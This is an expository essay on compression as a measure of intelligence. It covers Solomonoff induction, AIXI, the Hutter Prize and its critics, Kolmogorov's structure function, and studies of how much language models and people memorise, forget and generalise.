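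### Solomonoff induction

Hutter's theory builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose someone has seen the bits 01010101 and wants to predict the next one. Infinitely many programs print a string that starts with those eight bits, but some print 0 next and others print 1. Solomonoff gave each program a weight of 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs printing 0 next.

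Suppose only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 20 bits long, alternates for eight bits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits.

This method learns quickly in any world that a short program can describe. If a program of l bits gives the true probabilities, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most about l bits in total compared with predicting from those probabilities, however long it runs. The reasoning is the same as for the agent that spread its trust equally over 1,000 theories and lost at most ten bits.

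### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter turned this predictor into an ideal agent, AIXI. It chooses each action as follows:

1. Find every program that could be running the world, meaning every program that would have produced all the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−l).
3. For every possible plan, work out the average future reward over all these programs, using the weights.
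4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, summarises the result by saying that the best strategy is to guess that the shortest program consistent with the evidence controls the world. This is a slight simplification, because AIXI averages over all the programs that fit the evidence, giving the most weight to the short ones.

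AIXI uses its goal only in step 3. Before that, a program has to account for every observation, including any noise, so AIXI in effect compresses its past losslessly whatever its goal. This is the theoretical basis for measuring intelligence by lossless compression. But a compression score covers only the first two steps, because a compressor makes predictions and never has to choose an action.

### The Hutter Prize

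Hutter has tested the idea since 2006 with the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, better known as the Hutter Prize. Since 2020, contestants have had to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006 (Mahoney, *About the Test Data*, 2006).

Hutter argues that understanding a text makes it easier to compress. In his example, a sentence gives the number of types of something and then names two, but the number is missing. A reader who can count will give the word "two" a high probability, so it takes few bits to encode.

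A contestant's score is the size of an archive that unpacks itself plus the size of the program that made it, so nobody gains by hiding the text inside a program. Everything must run on a single processor core, without a GPU, in less than 10 GB of memory and within about 50 hours. A winner must beat the record by at least 1% and receives €5,000 for each percentage point of improvement.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll are first in the record table of the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. In September 2024, they earned €7,950 when their program fx2-cmix compressed the prize's file to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size. The next winner must compress it below 109,685,197 bytes. Programmers have continued to submit entries, including *cmix-obias* in 2026, but the table lists no later award.

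The record works out at 0.89 bits per character. Shannon estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on how well people guessed the next letter of a text. These figures are only loosely comparable, so they don't show that fx2-cmix predicts text about as well as a person. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and formatting codes, much of which is easier to predict than prose, and Shannon's texts had no capitals or punctuation.

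In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that a better score means more intelligence. He points out that winning programs often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and argues that deep understanding of a text adds more bits to a program than it saves. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 bytes to write down and saves two bits per use has to be used 4,000 times before it helps. The main changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include a new order for the articles and some language processing, which Fraser describes as simple.

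Hutter answers that a good compressor should learn such rules from the text, so nobody has to write them into the program. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the current winners have learned much about the world. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) calls compressing one file "a limited measure of intelligence" and cites Huang and colleagues' finding that language models that compress new text better also tend to score better on other tests. So there is more evidence for the general thesis than for using this particular file to measure intelligence.

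### Why Hutter requires lossless compression

Hutter answers the objection that lossless compressors waste effort on spelling mistakes partly by pointing out that Wikipedia contains few mistakes and that all contestants have to encode the same ones. Mahoney adds that a lossy contest would need human judges to decide whether a rewritten text had kept its meaning, and that it would save few bits. If a sentence can be phrased in 1,000 equally good ways, ignoring the choice saves only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

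Hutter's more important reason is that nobody can be sure in advance which details are noise. Keyboards in some countries have Y and Z swapped, so a typo that exchanges them is a clue to the writer's country, and perhaps to the kind of article. Someone who corrected all the typos first would never find this pattern.

In a more serious example from science, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. The discrepancy is about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. If astronomers had dismissed it as measurement error, they would have thrown away some of the best early evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity.

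Hutter also points out that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a list of corrections. Suppose a simple rule correctly gives 990 of the 1,000 bits in a record. Listing the positions of the ten exceptions takes about 10 bits each, or 100 bits. Arithmetic coding is more efficient. It records whether the rule is right for each bit, using probabilities of 99% for "right" and 1% for "wrong". Each success then costs log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, and each exception costs log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The total is

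990 × 0.0145 + 10 × 6.64 ≈ 81 bits.

If the rule takes 50 bits to describe, the exact record takes 131 bits instead of 1,000. The table shows how this total depends on the rule's accuracy.

| Share of bits the rule gets right | Bits for corrections | Total with a 50-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 11 | 61 |
| 99% | 81 | 131 |
| 90% | 469 | 519 |
| 75% | 811 | 861 |
| 60% | 971 | 1,021 |

A rule can be wrong a quarter of the time and still shorten the record. But in a record of only 1,000 bits, a rule with 60% accuracy saves fewer bits than it takes to describe.

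Converting lossy compression to lossless by adding corrections also distinguishes discovering a pattern from discarding information. Allowing errors in 1% of 1,000 fair coin flips saves at most 81 bits, and correcting those errors takes the same 81 bits. The lossless score doesn't improve, since nothing was discovered about the coin.

### What the conversion cannot reward

So only some of the insights that help lossy compression can also improve a lossless score. Mahoney explains that JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour. Each pixel has one brightness value and two colour values, so a block of four pixels has 12 values. JPEG commonly keeps all four brightness values but only two colour values for the whole block, which halves the number of values to store.

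Making the image lossless again requires restoring the missing colour values. This may take few extra bits, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. But a programmer who knew nothing about human eyesight could exploit that similarity too. Knowing what people fail to notice does not make the missing values easier to predict, so it does not help in a lossless compression contest.

Lossless compression measures knowledge of the data but not knowledge of what the user of the data needs, although the latter can also save a great deal of memory.

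### Should an agent keep the corrections?

The conversion gives a way to score a lossy compressor, but it doesn't determine what an agent should remember. An agent with 1,310 bits of memory could keep ten records like the one above exactly, at 131 bits each, or it could discard the corrections and keep the rules for 26 records, each 99% accurate. If none of its decisions depend on the exceptions, the second choice is better. The night guard's manager similarly kept one bit out of a year's log and lost no ability to predict.

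Hutter accepts that human brains are probably lossy, but says he aims to create rational intelligence, not to imitate the brain. He argues that storing apparent noise does no harm and allows people to reconsider it later. Mercury's orbit shows that reconsidering it can be useful, but storing it is harmless only if memory is unlimited. An agent with limited memory might keep apparent noise for a while, look for a pattern in it, and then discard whatever still looks random.

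An agent doesn't have to store the data to get a lossless compression score. For each letter of a text, an examiner can ask the agent for its probabilities for the next letter, reveal the letter, and count the bits needed to encode it using those probabilities. The total shows how well the agent would compress the text, even if the agent has forgotten most of it.

This helps to explain why people are poor compressors despite being good readers. As Mahoney notes, people know that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". But to decompress a file, they would have to reproduce the exact probabilities they used to compress it, and human judgements change from moment to moment. Computers can do this easily because they can repeat a calculation exactly, which has little to do with understanding the text.

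### When most of the data is noise

Wikipedia is unusually favourable to Hutter's argument because so little of it is noise. Mahoney estimated in 2006 that good-quality speech took about 8,000 bits per second to store, while a compressed transcript would need only about 20, or 0.25% as much. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in one image dataset looked random to the models they tested.

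Noise does not mislead a predictor with unlimited resources. Suppose two programs reproduce the same recording, and each has to include the same million bits of noise, but one also contains 100 bits of rules and the other 120. Solomonoff's method gives them weights of 2^(−1,000,100) and 2^(−1,000,120), so the shorter program gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the longer one, the same ratio as without the noise. Hutter relies on the same fact when he points out that all contestants have to encode the same errors.

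Noise can make a lossless compression contest useless. If noise made up 99.5% of the best archive, a contestant who eliminated everything else would shrink the archive by only 0.5% and would win nothing if the rules required a 1% improvement.

It can also draw effort away from what matters. Suppose a security camera takes pictures of a million pixels, each with two bits of random sensor noise. A compressor with slightly wrong probabilities for the noise might use 2.02 bits per pixel instead of 2, which wastes 20,000 bits per picture. If recognising a person at the door saves 2,000 bits, an engineer who wants a better score should work on the noise first, even though the camera's owner would prefer a system that recognises people. A small agent that learned only by reducing its total number of bits could have the same problem, which is LeCun's complaint about predicting leaves.

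### Choosing what to discard

If an agent can't keep everything, what it should keep depends on its goals. For someone who only wants to know what a caller said, a transcript of the voicemail is enough, even though it discards the 99.75% of the recording that isn't words. A doctor listening for signs of illness or a detective trying to identify the caller needs the sound of the voice, which the transcript leaves out.

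Choosing well what to discard can take a lot of intelligence, and a lossless compression contest doesn't test this ability. A student's half-page of notes on a lecture may show more understanding than a perfect recording, because the student had to decide what mattered.

But a lossy contest needs a measure of error, since otherwise a program could win by discarding everything. In choosing that measure, the organisers have to decide which losses matter, which is part of what they wanted to test the program on. Measuring how well an agent achieves its goals with limited memory avoids this problem, but the result depends on the goals.

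This dependence may be weaker than it looks, because some information is useful for almost any goal. Nearly every agent benefits from knowing that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, while knowledge of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, helps with far fewer goals. Writing DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T leaves out most of the chemistry but is useful for many kinds of biology. A hash of that string, which is a short scrambled code computed from it, is useful for little more than checking whether two strings match. Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, is known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different agents would find the same summaries of the world useful.

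Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries. In a sealed container of gas, collisions soon make the starting positions of individual molecules useless for prediction, while the total energy stays the same. Temperature is useful for goals as different as an engineer's and a cook's, but the position of a molecule isn't useful for either.

If this is right, a good lossless compressor would already have found many of the patterns a lossy one needs. The agent's goals would still determine how much detail to add. A 50,000-page book about earwax could leave out a fact that matters to an ear surgeon, while a sentence is enough for most people.

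### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the regularities in a single string from its noise. He treated a model as a set of strings that includes the one observed. A shorthand description of the string then has two parts, a description of the set and a number that picks out the string from the set. The structure function gives the smallest possible second part for each limit α on the first:

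s(α) = the minimum of log₂ |S| over all sets S that contain the string and have K(S) ≤ α.

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set S, and K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S. In the example of the record with ten exceptions, the figures are based on the assumptions that no shorter description of the record exists and that five of the exceptions fall in each half.

| Set of strings | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
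|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Those that break the rule exactly ten times | 50 | 78 | 128 |
| The same, with the first five exceptions listed | 90 | 38 | 128 |
| The record alone | 128 | 0 | 128 |

(Picking out the record takes 78 bits instead of 81 because the set already fixes the number of exceptions.)

Going from the first row to the second adds 40 bits to the model and saves 922 elsewhere. After that, each bit added to the model saves only one elsewhere, because the added bits only record exceptions. The best model is the smallest one that reaches the lowest total. Its 50 bits contain all the regularity in the record, and the other 78 bits of the total are noise.

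Separating regularity from the remaining information connects lossless and lossy compression. A lossless contest measures the total of 128 bits, while a learner with little memory can keep the 50 bits of regularity and drop the rest. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy make a similar division for an observer with limited computing time. The time limit matters in practice because nobody can compute the structure function in general.

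An agent that could perfectly separate regularity from noise would still not know what to keep. A random ten-digit phone number is about 33 bits of noise by Kolmogorov's standard, but a caller needs every digit. Most people can safely forget a wallpaper pattern, even though it is all regularity.

### Gwern's criticism of the prize

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern (2026), a pseudonymous writer on AI, accepts that compression measures intelligence but argues that counting the model's size as part of the compressed size excludes modern AI. The record is about 110 MB, so a larger model cannot win even if it predicts every character perfectly. Large language models can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

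The test file would have to be enormous for a larger model's savings to offset its size. Gwern considers a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model breaks even only after 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 800 terabytes, which is 800,000 times the length of enwik9. Gwern also finds that the Hutter Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

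Hutter's partial answer is to train the network while it compresses. The network predicts the next piece of text, the compressor encodes that piece using the prediction, and the network then learns from it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats every step, so it ends up with the same trained network, and the compressed file doesn't have to include it.

Tommy He's tufazip, released in October 2026, works largely in this way. Its network has 163 million adjustable numbers, which would take about 326 MB at two bytes each. But the starting network stored in the archive takes up only 4.33 MB, and the total size is 105,388,353 bytes, smaller than the prize record.

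However, tufazip needs two high-end Nvidia GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file, according to Downing's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (2026). That breaks the prize's rules, so He entered it in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same file and ranks programs only by size. Downing reports that about a dozen compressors that combine neural networks with other methods make the file even smaller.

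The size rule by itself therefore allows large networks but excludes large amounts of knowledge learned from anything other than the file. Modern language models depend on such knowledge, so Gwern's criticism is right about them. The time limit and the ban on GPUs exclude programs like tufazip.

Gwern proposes testing models on text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would submit a model, and the organisers would later measure how well it predicted new Wikipedia edits with a fixed amount of computing. Models couldn't memorise the answers, so the scoring wouldn't need to count their size against them. Each model would also be given the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. Mahoney had considered using a secret test file, but wanted anyone to be able to verify the results. Future text could allow both secrecy and verification, because it is unknown when contestants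 submit their models and public afterwards.

This contest would still measure prediction in bits, as the Hutter Prize does. But Gwern suggests that the organisers might first remove vandalism and obvious edit wars. That step is lossy, and the organisers would have to decide before the contest what counts as noise.

### AIXI has to be approximated too

Nobody can run the ideal agent behind all this. AIXI has to find every program that fits its observations, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The perfect compressor is impossible for a related reason. Mahoney gives a short proof that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string:

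1. Suppose such a program exists.
2. Write a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits.
3. The second program might be 10,000 bits long. It would then be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the second program is longer, a larger number than a million gives the same result.)

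Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a limited time t per step. This version is computable, but the work for each decision grows in proportion to t × 2^l. With l = 100, there are about 10³⁰ programs. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

So the theory that best supports lossless compression describes an agent, AIXI, that we can only approximate. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to be ready for any world that a program could produce. An intelligent agent that deals with only one world doesn't necessarily need an approximate model of it. A noughts and crosses program, for example, can model its game exactly.

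## What do language models and people keep and discard?

AIXI is purely theoretical, but researchers can measure what language models and people do with information. The evidence from language models seems contradictory. A language model paired with the right coder can compress a text without losing a single character, yet its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold only a lossy version of the text it learned from.

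Both statements are true because they describe different things. The lossless version of a text is the weights plus a compressed file, while the lossy version is the weights alone.

### Storing the surprises

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to turn a whole text into one number:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
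2. Divide it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
3. Keep the part that belongs to the token that actually comes next, and divide that part in the same way for the token after it.
4. At the end of the text, store a short binary number that lies inside the remaining interval.

If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and identifying it takes about six bits. The decoder runs the same model, finds the token whose part of the interval contains the encoded number, then repeats this for the next token. Tokens to which the model assigned a high probability take up almost no space, so most of the file encodes the unlikely ones.

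Lossless compression with a language model works on any text, including text written after the model's training ended, so it doesn't show that the text is in the weights.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, images and recorded speech. They compared Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, with two standard compression programs and a small network trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original.

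| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small network | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorised text may have helped with the first column. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results for images and speech, because Chinchilla learned almost entirely from text. It apparently picked up the patterns in each 2,048-byte piece while processing it. The small network could not do this, and its output for the images was more than twice the size of the originals.

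The figure in the last row is so large because the weights take up 140 GB. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 GB of text before it saved space compared with LZMA2.

Smaller models can avoid this problem. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained networks of at most 40 MB on 165 GB of data. Even counting its weights, the best one shrank a gigabyte of audio that wasn't in its training data to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. But these networks did badly on kinds of data missing from their training.

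Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding is Compression*, gave Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, extra training on medical or legal text. The model then compressed such text almost three times as well as the best traditional program, not counting the space its weights take up. This improvement was possible because older programs were far from Shannon's entropy limit. No lossless code can beat that limit on average, although Li and colleagues describe their results as breaking through it.

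### How much fits in the weights?

Princeton University's essay on lossy compression argues that a language model has to discard most of its training text because it doesn't have room to store it all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in *How much do language models memorize?*

They trained small models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can learn to predict a particular one only by memorising it. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a string can be encoded in 100 bits using a trained model's probabilities, the model has memorised the other 604.

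When there were few strings, the models memorised every string completely. With more strings, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another name for a weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing.

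These figures are lower limits, because a model trained with a better method might store more. They also depend on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found a much lower capacity.

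| What the parameters had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, in a model trained from scratch | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Invented facts | About 2 |
| Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.0 |
| Random labels | About 0.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could store 3.6 GB at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues put its training text, 15 trillion tokens, at about 7 TB, almost 2,000 times as much. At four characters per token, the raw text would be nearer 60 TB, so 7 TB is roughly its size after very good lossless compression. On average, the model has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens of training text, or about a page.

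Nobody has measured the capacity of a model this large with random strings. But even if every bit of every 16-bit parameter held training text, the weights would be more than 400 times too small to hold all of it, so they must be a lossy record.

But the losses are uneven. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. At the Hutter Prize record's compression ratio, the book would take about 50 KB, a tiny part of the roughly 30 GB the model could hold. Language models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, and people often quote famous books.

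### Memorising first, generalising later

A language model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have seen the answer or worked it out, so predicting a passage well doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 150 bits specific to that passage.

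They applied this to models trained on different amounts of web text. When the models had enough capacity for all the text, they mostly memorised it. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

With enough training text, the models could complete passages they hadn't seen about as often as passages they had, so successful completions came from knowledge of the language rather than memory of the passage. Because Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the text, this result doesn't apply to a book that appears in the training data many times.

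### What a model keeps while it reads

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the Princeton essay, studied representations rather than weights. Representations are the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it reads a text. The paper estimated how much information these contain about the token the model has just read, which it calls complexity, and about the next token, which it calls expressivity. A good lossy code for prediction would have high expressivity and little unnecessary complexity.

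They followed OLMo2, a family of open models whose makers also released versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the representations first gained information about the next token. Later, as the model's predictions improved more slowly, the representations steadily lost information about the current token. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress much in the later phase.

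Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills.

| Property of the representations | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that used their bits more efficiently therefore tended to do better, but a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in their performance unexplained. Information about people's preferences was a stronger predictor, so what a model keeps matters as well as how compactly it keeps it.

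The evidence that models discard information as they read is limited, because the method behind it sorts representations roughly by direction and can miss small differences between them. In October 2025, Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard language models almost always give different texts different representations, and they recovered the exact input text from those representations. Much of the "discarded" information may therefore remain in differences too small for the method to detect reliably.

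Compact representations also don't prove that a model has forgotten its training data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of a network that memorises the correct label for every training image. The network could represent each image by just its label, "cat" or "dog", which looks extremely compressed. But to produce those labels, it needs a long list of images stored in its weights.

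### How many tones can a person name?

People also have limits that can be measured in bits. In 1952 the psychologist Irwin Pollack played tones of different pitches and asked listeners to identify each one by number, telling them the correct number after each answer. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones and few with four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

Listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information about which tone had sounded, however many tones there were. That is enough to tell about six tones apart. Identifying one of 14 tones takes 3.8 bits, so listeners could at best sort the 14 into about six groups and guess within each.

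People can hear much smaller differences between two tones played one after the other, so their ears don't set the limit. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches hardly helped. Rate-distortion theory explains this result, because a listener with a fixed number of bits makes larger errors when the range is wider.

In 2012 Sims, Jacobs and Knill, in *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory*, applied the theory to what people remember for a few seconds after seeing it. Suppose someone has to remember the tilts of several lines, and the tilts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The best possible memory with R bits for each line has a typical error of

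σ / 2^R.

Each extra bit halves the error. The table shows what this predicts for a person with four bits in total, divided equally among the lines. (The four bits are only an illustration.)

| Lines to remember | Bits per line | Error if σ is 16° | Error if σ is 32° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1° | 2° |
| 2 | 2 | 4° | 8° |
| 4 | 1 | 8° | 16° |
| 8 | 0.5 | 11° | 23° |

If memory blurred every tilt by a fixed amount, the last two columns would be the same. To test this, Sims and colleagues varied how widely the features differed, as well as how many items people had to remember. People remembered more precisely when the features differed less, as the theory predicts.

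People also discard different information depending on the task. Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) taught people to sort pictures of plants into categories. For some, leaf width determined the category and leaf angle was irrelevant. In a later memory test, people became relatively more sensitive to the feature that had determined the category.

### Expertise and long-term memory

Knowledge of a subject makes it easier to remember, just as a better model makes data easier to compress. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared, because knowledge of chess doesn't help predict a random board. *Optimal forgetting* uses rate-distortion theory to explain this kind of effect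 in memories of events.

People may need to store only a few bits per picture to do remarkably well on a test of long-term memory. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed adults 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. The adults then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before 93% of the time. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that, under a simple model, this accuracy requires 13.8 bits per picture.

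In that model, each picture gets a random code of 13.8 bits, which allows about 14,000 codes. The 2,500 pictures use about 16% of them, so a new picture has about a 16% chance of matching a stored code. When it does, the person has to guess and is wrong half the time, which gives an error rate of about 8%, close to what Brady and colleagues found.

All 2,500 codes together would take about 4 KB, which is the least that would explain the result, and people may well remember much more. When the two pictures showed similar objects, such as two different bells, people still chose correctly almost 90% of the time, which they could not have done by remembering only the type of object.

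### Is generalisation a side effect of limited memory?

A bird that becomes ill after eating a butterfly also avoids butterflies that look similar. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially as the difference between two things grows. In 2018 Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the pattern from limited capacity. In the best possible code with too few bits, the probability of recording x as y is proportional to

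p(y) e^(−s·d(x, y)),

where p(y) is how often the code uses y, d(x, y) is the cost of confusing the two, and s is larger for agents with more capacity. An efficient memory thus mixes up similar things often and very different things hardly ever.

If Sims is right, generalisation is a by-product of limited memory. But Shepard had already derived a similar pattern without assuming any limit on memory. A bird that remembers the first butterfly perfectly still doesn't know which other butterflies are poisonous, and has reason to suspect the most similar ones. So we can't tell from the exponential pattern alone whether forgetting causes generalisation.

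### Do people and models form the same concepts?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and more than 40 language models group things. The human data came from psychology experiments in the 1970s that covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People also rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

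Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group words by the numbers that represent them in each model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018 trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models matched people's sense of typicality much less closely. The correlation between people's typicality ratings and how similar a model's numbers for an item were to its numbers for the category was below 0.2 in most modern models and 0.38 in BERT.

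Shani and colleagues also scored each set of groups by adding two quantities. The first is the number of bits needed to identify a word's group, which is five if 1,024 words fall into 32 equal groups. The second is the average squared distance between a word's numbers and the centre of its group. The models' groups had lower total scores than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep richer meanings.

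This conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. The distances come from the model's own numbers, and k-means chooses groups to make those distances small, so human categories could hardly do better on that measure, however good they are. The researchers also made the groups themselves from the model's numbers, and nothing shows that the model uses them.

The scores also had no clear relationship with how well the models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This does not contradict the correlation Conklin and colleagues found, because they measured how efficient representations are for predicting text, not how neatly single words fall into groups. The results on typicality are more informative, since they come from comparing the models directly with people's judgements. They suggest that models and people can agree on what counts as a bird and still keep different information about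 birds.

### Can a mind generalise without forgetting?

People and language models discard information, but that doesn't show that every intelligent agent has to. Likewise, every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, but aeroplanes don't. People and language models have far less memory than they would need to keep everything, so they would have to discard most of it even if forgetting had no other benefit. The Princeton University essay makes the stronger claim that keeping a lossless record is only memorisation, and that losing detail forces a learner to form abstractions.

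People with exceptional memories seem to offer a test of the idea that too much detail gets in the way of abstraction. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long lists years after hearing them once. Shereshevsky had trouble with metaphors and faces, and he once memorised a table of numbers without noticing that its rows followed a simple pattern (1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5 and so on). This fits the idea, but he also experienced sounds as vivid colours and images, which may have distracted him more than his memory did.

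The mathematician John von Neumann is a counterexample to the claim that an excellent memory prevents abstraction. Few people have been better at abstract thought. Yet when his colleague Herman Goldstine asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, von Neumann recited from it until Goldstine stopped him after ten or fifteen minutes. This story is an anecdote, but a single good counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

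Neither man had a lossless memory, and as far as anyone knows, nobody does. Some people can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 of them and found that they were about as likely as other people to form false memories, such as remembering a word that was missing from a list of related words. Human evidence can therefore show that remembering much more than usual is compatible with intelligence, but not what would happen to a person who forgot nothing.

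In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small neural networks on parts of arithmetic tables in which numbers start again from 0 after 96, as hours on a 24-hour clock do after 23. The networks first memorised the examples. Much later, they suddenly began to give correct answers for the rest of the table too, an effect called grokking. A full addition table has 9,409 entries and takes about 62,000 bits to store as a list, but the rule that generates it fits on one line. A network that learns the rule can still reproduce every example, so it has generalised without losing anything.

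That works because the table contains no noise. Real data contains noise, but a network can fit it and still generalise. Yang and colleagues studied networks that fit nearly all the labels of their training images. To measure how much each network had to learn, they compressed the labels in batches while training it, as tufazip does with text. They then subtracted the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels.

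If the batches take 40,000 bits and the final network would need only 500, the labels have put at most the difference, 39,500 bits, into the weights. This limit can be calculated without measuring the weights. On two standard sets of images, the difference had a correlation above 0.9 with the network's error on new images. Networks that needed fewer bits to learn the labels generalised better, and they could do so without getting any training labels wrong. They were lossless only about the labels and did not have to store the images.

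Forgetting sometimes makes a learner less accurate. In 2021 Gavin Brown and colleagues proved that for some learning problems, every sufficiently accurate method has to store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. In these problems, many categories have only one training example, and the learner can't tell from it which details it will need to recognise another member of the category.
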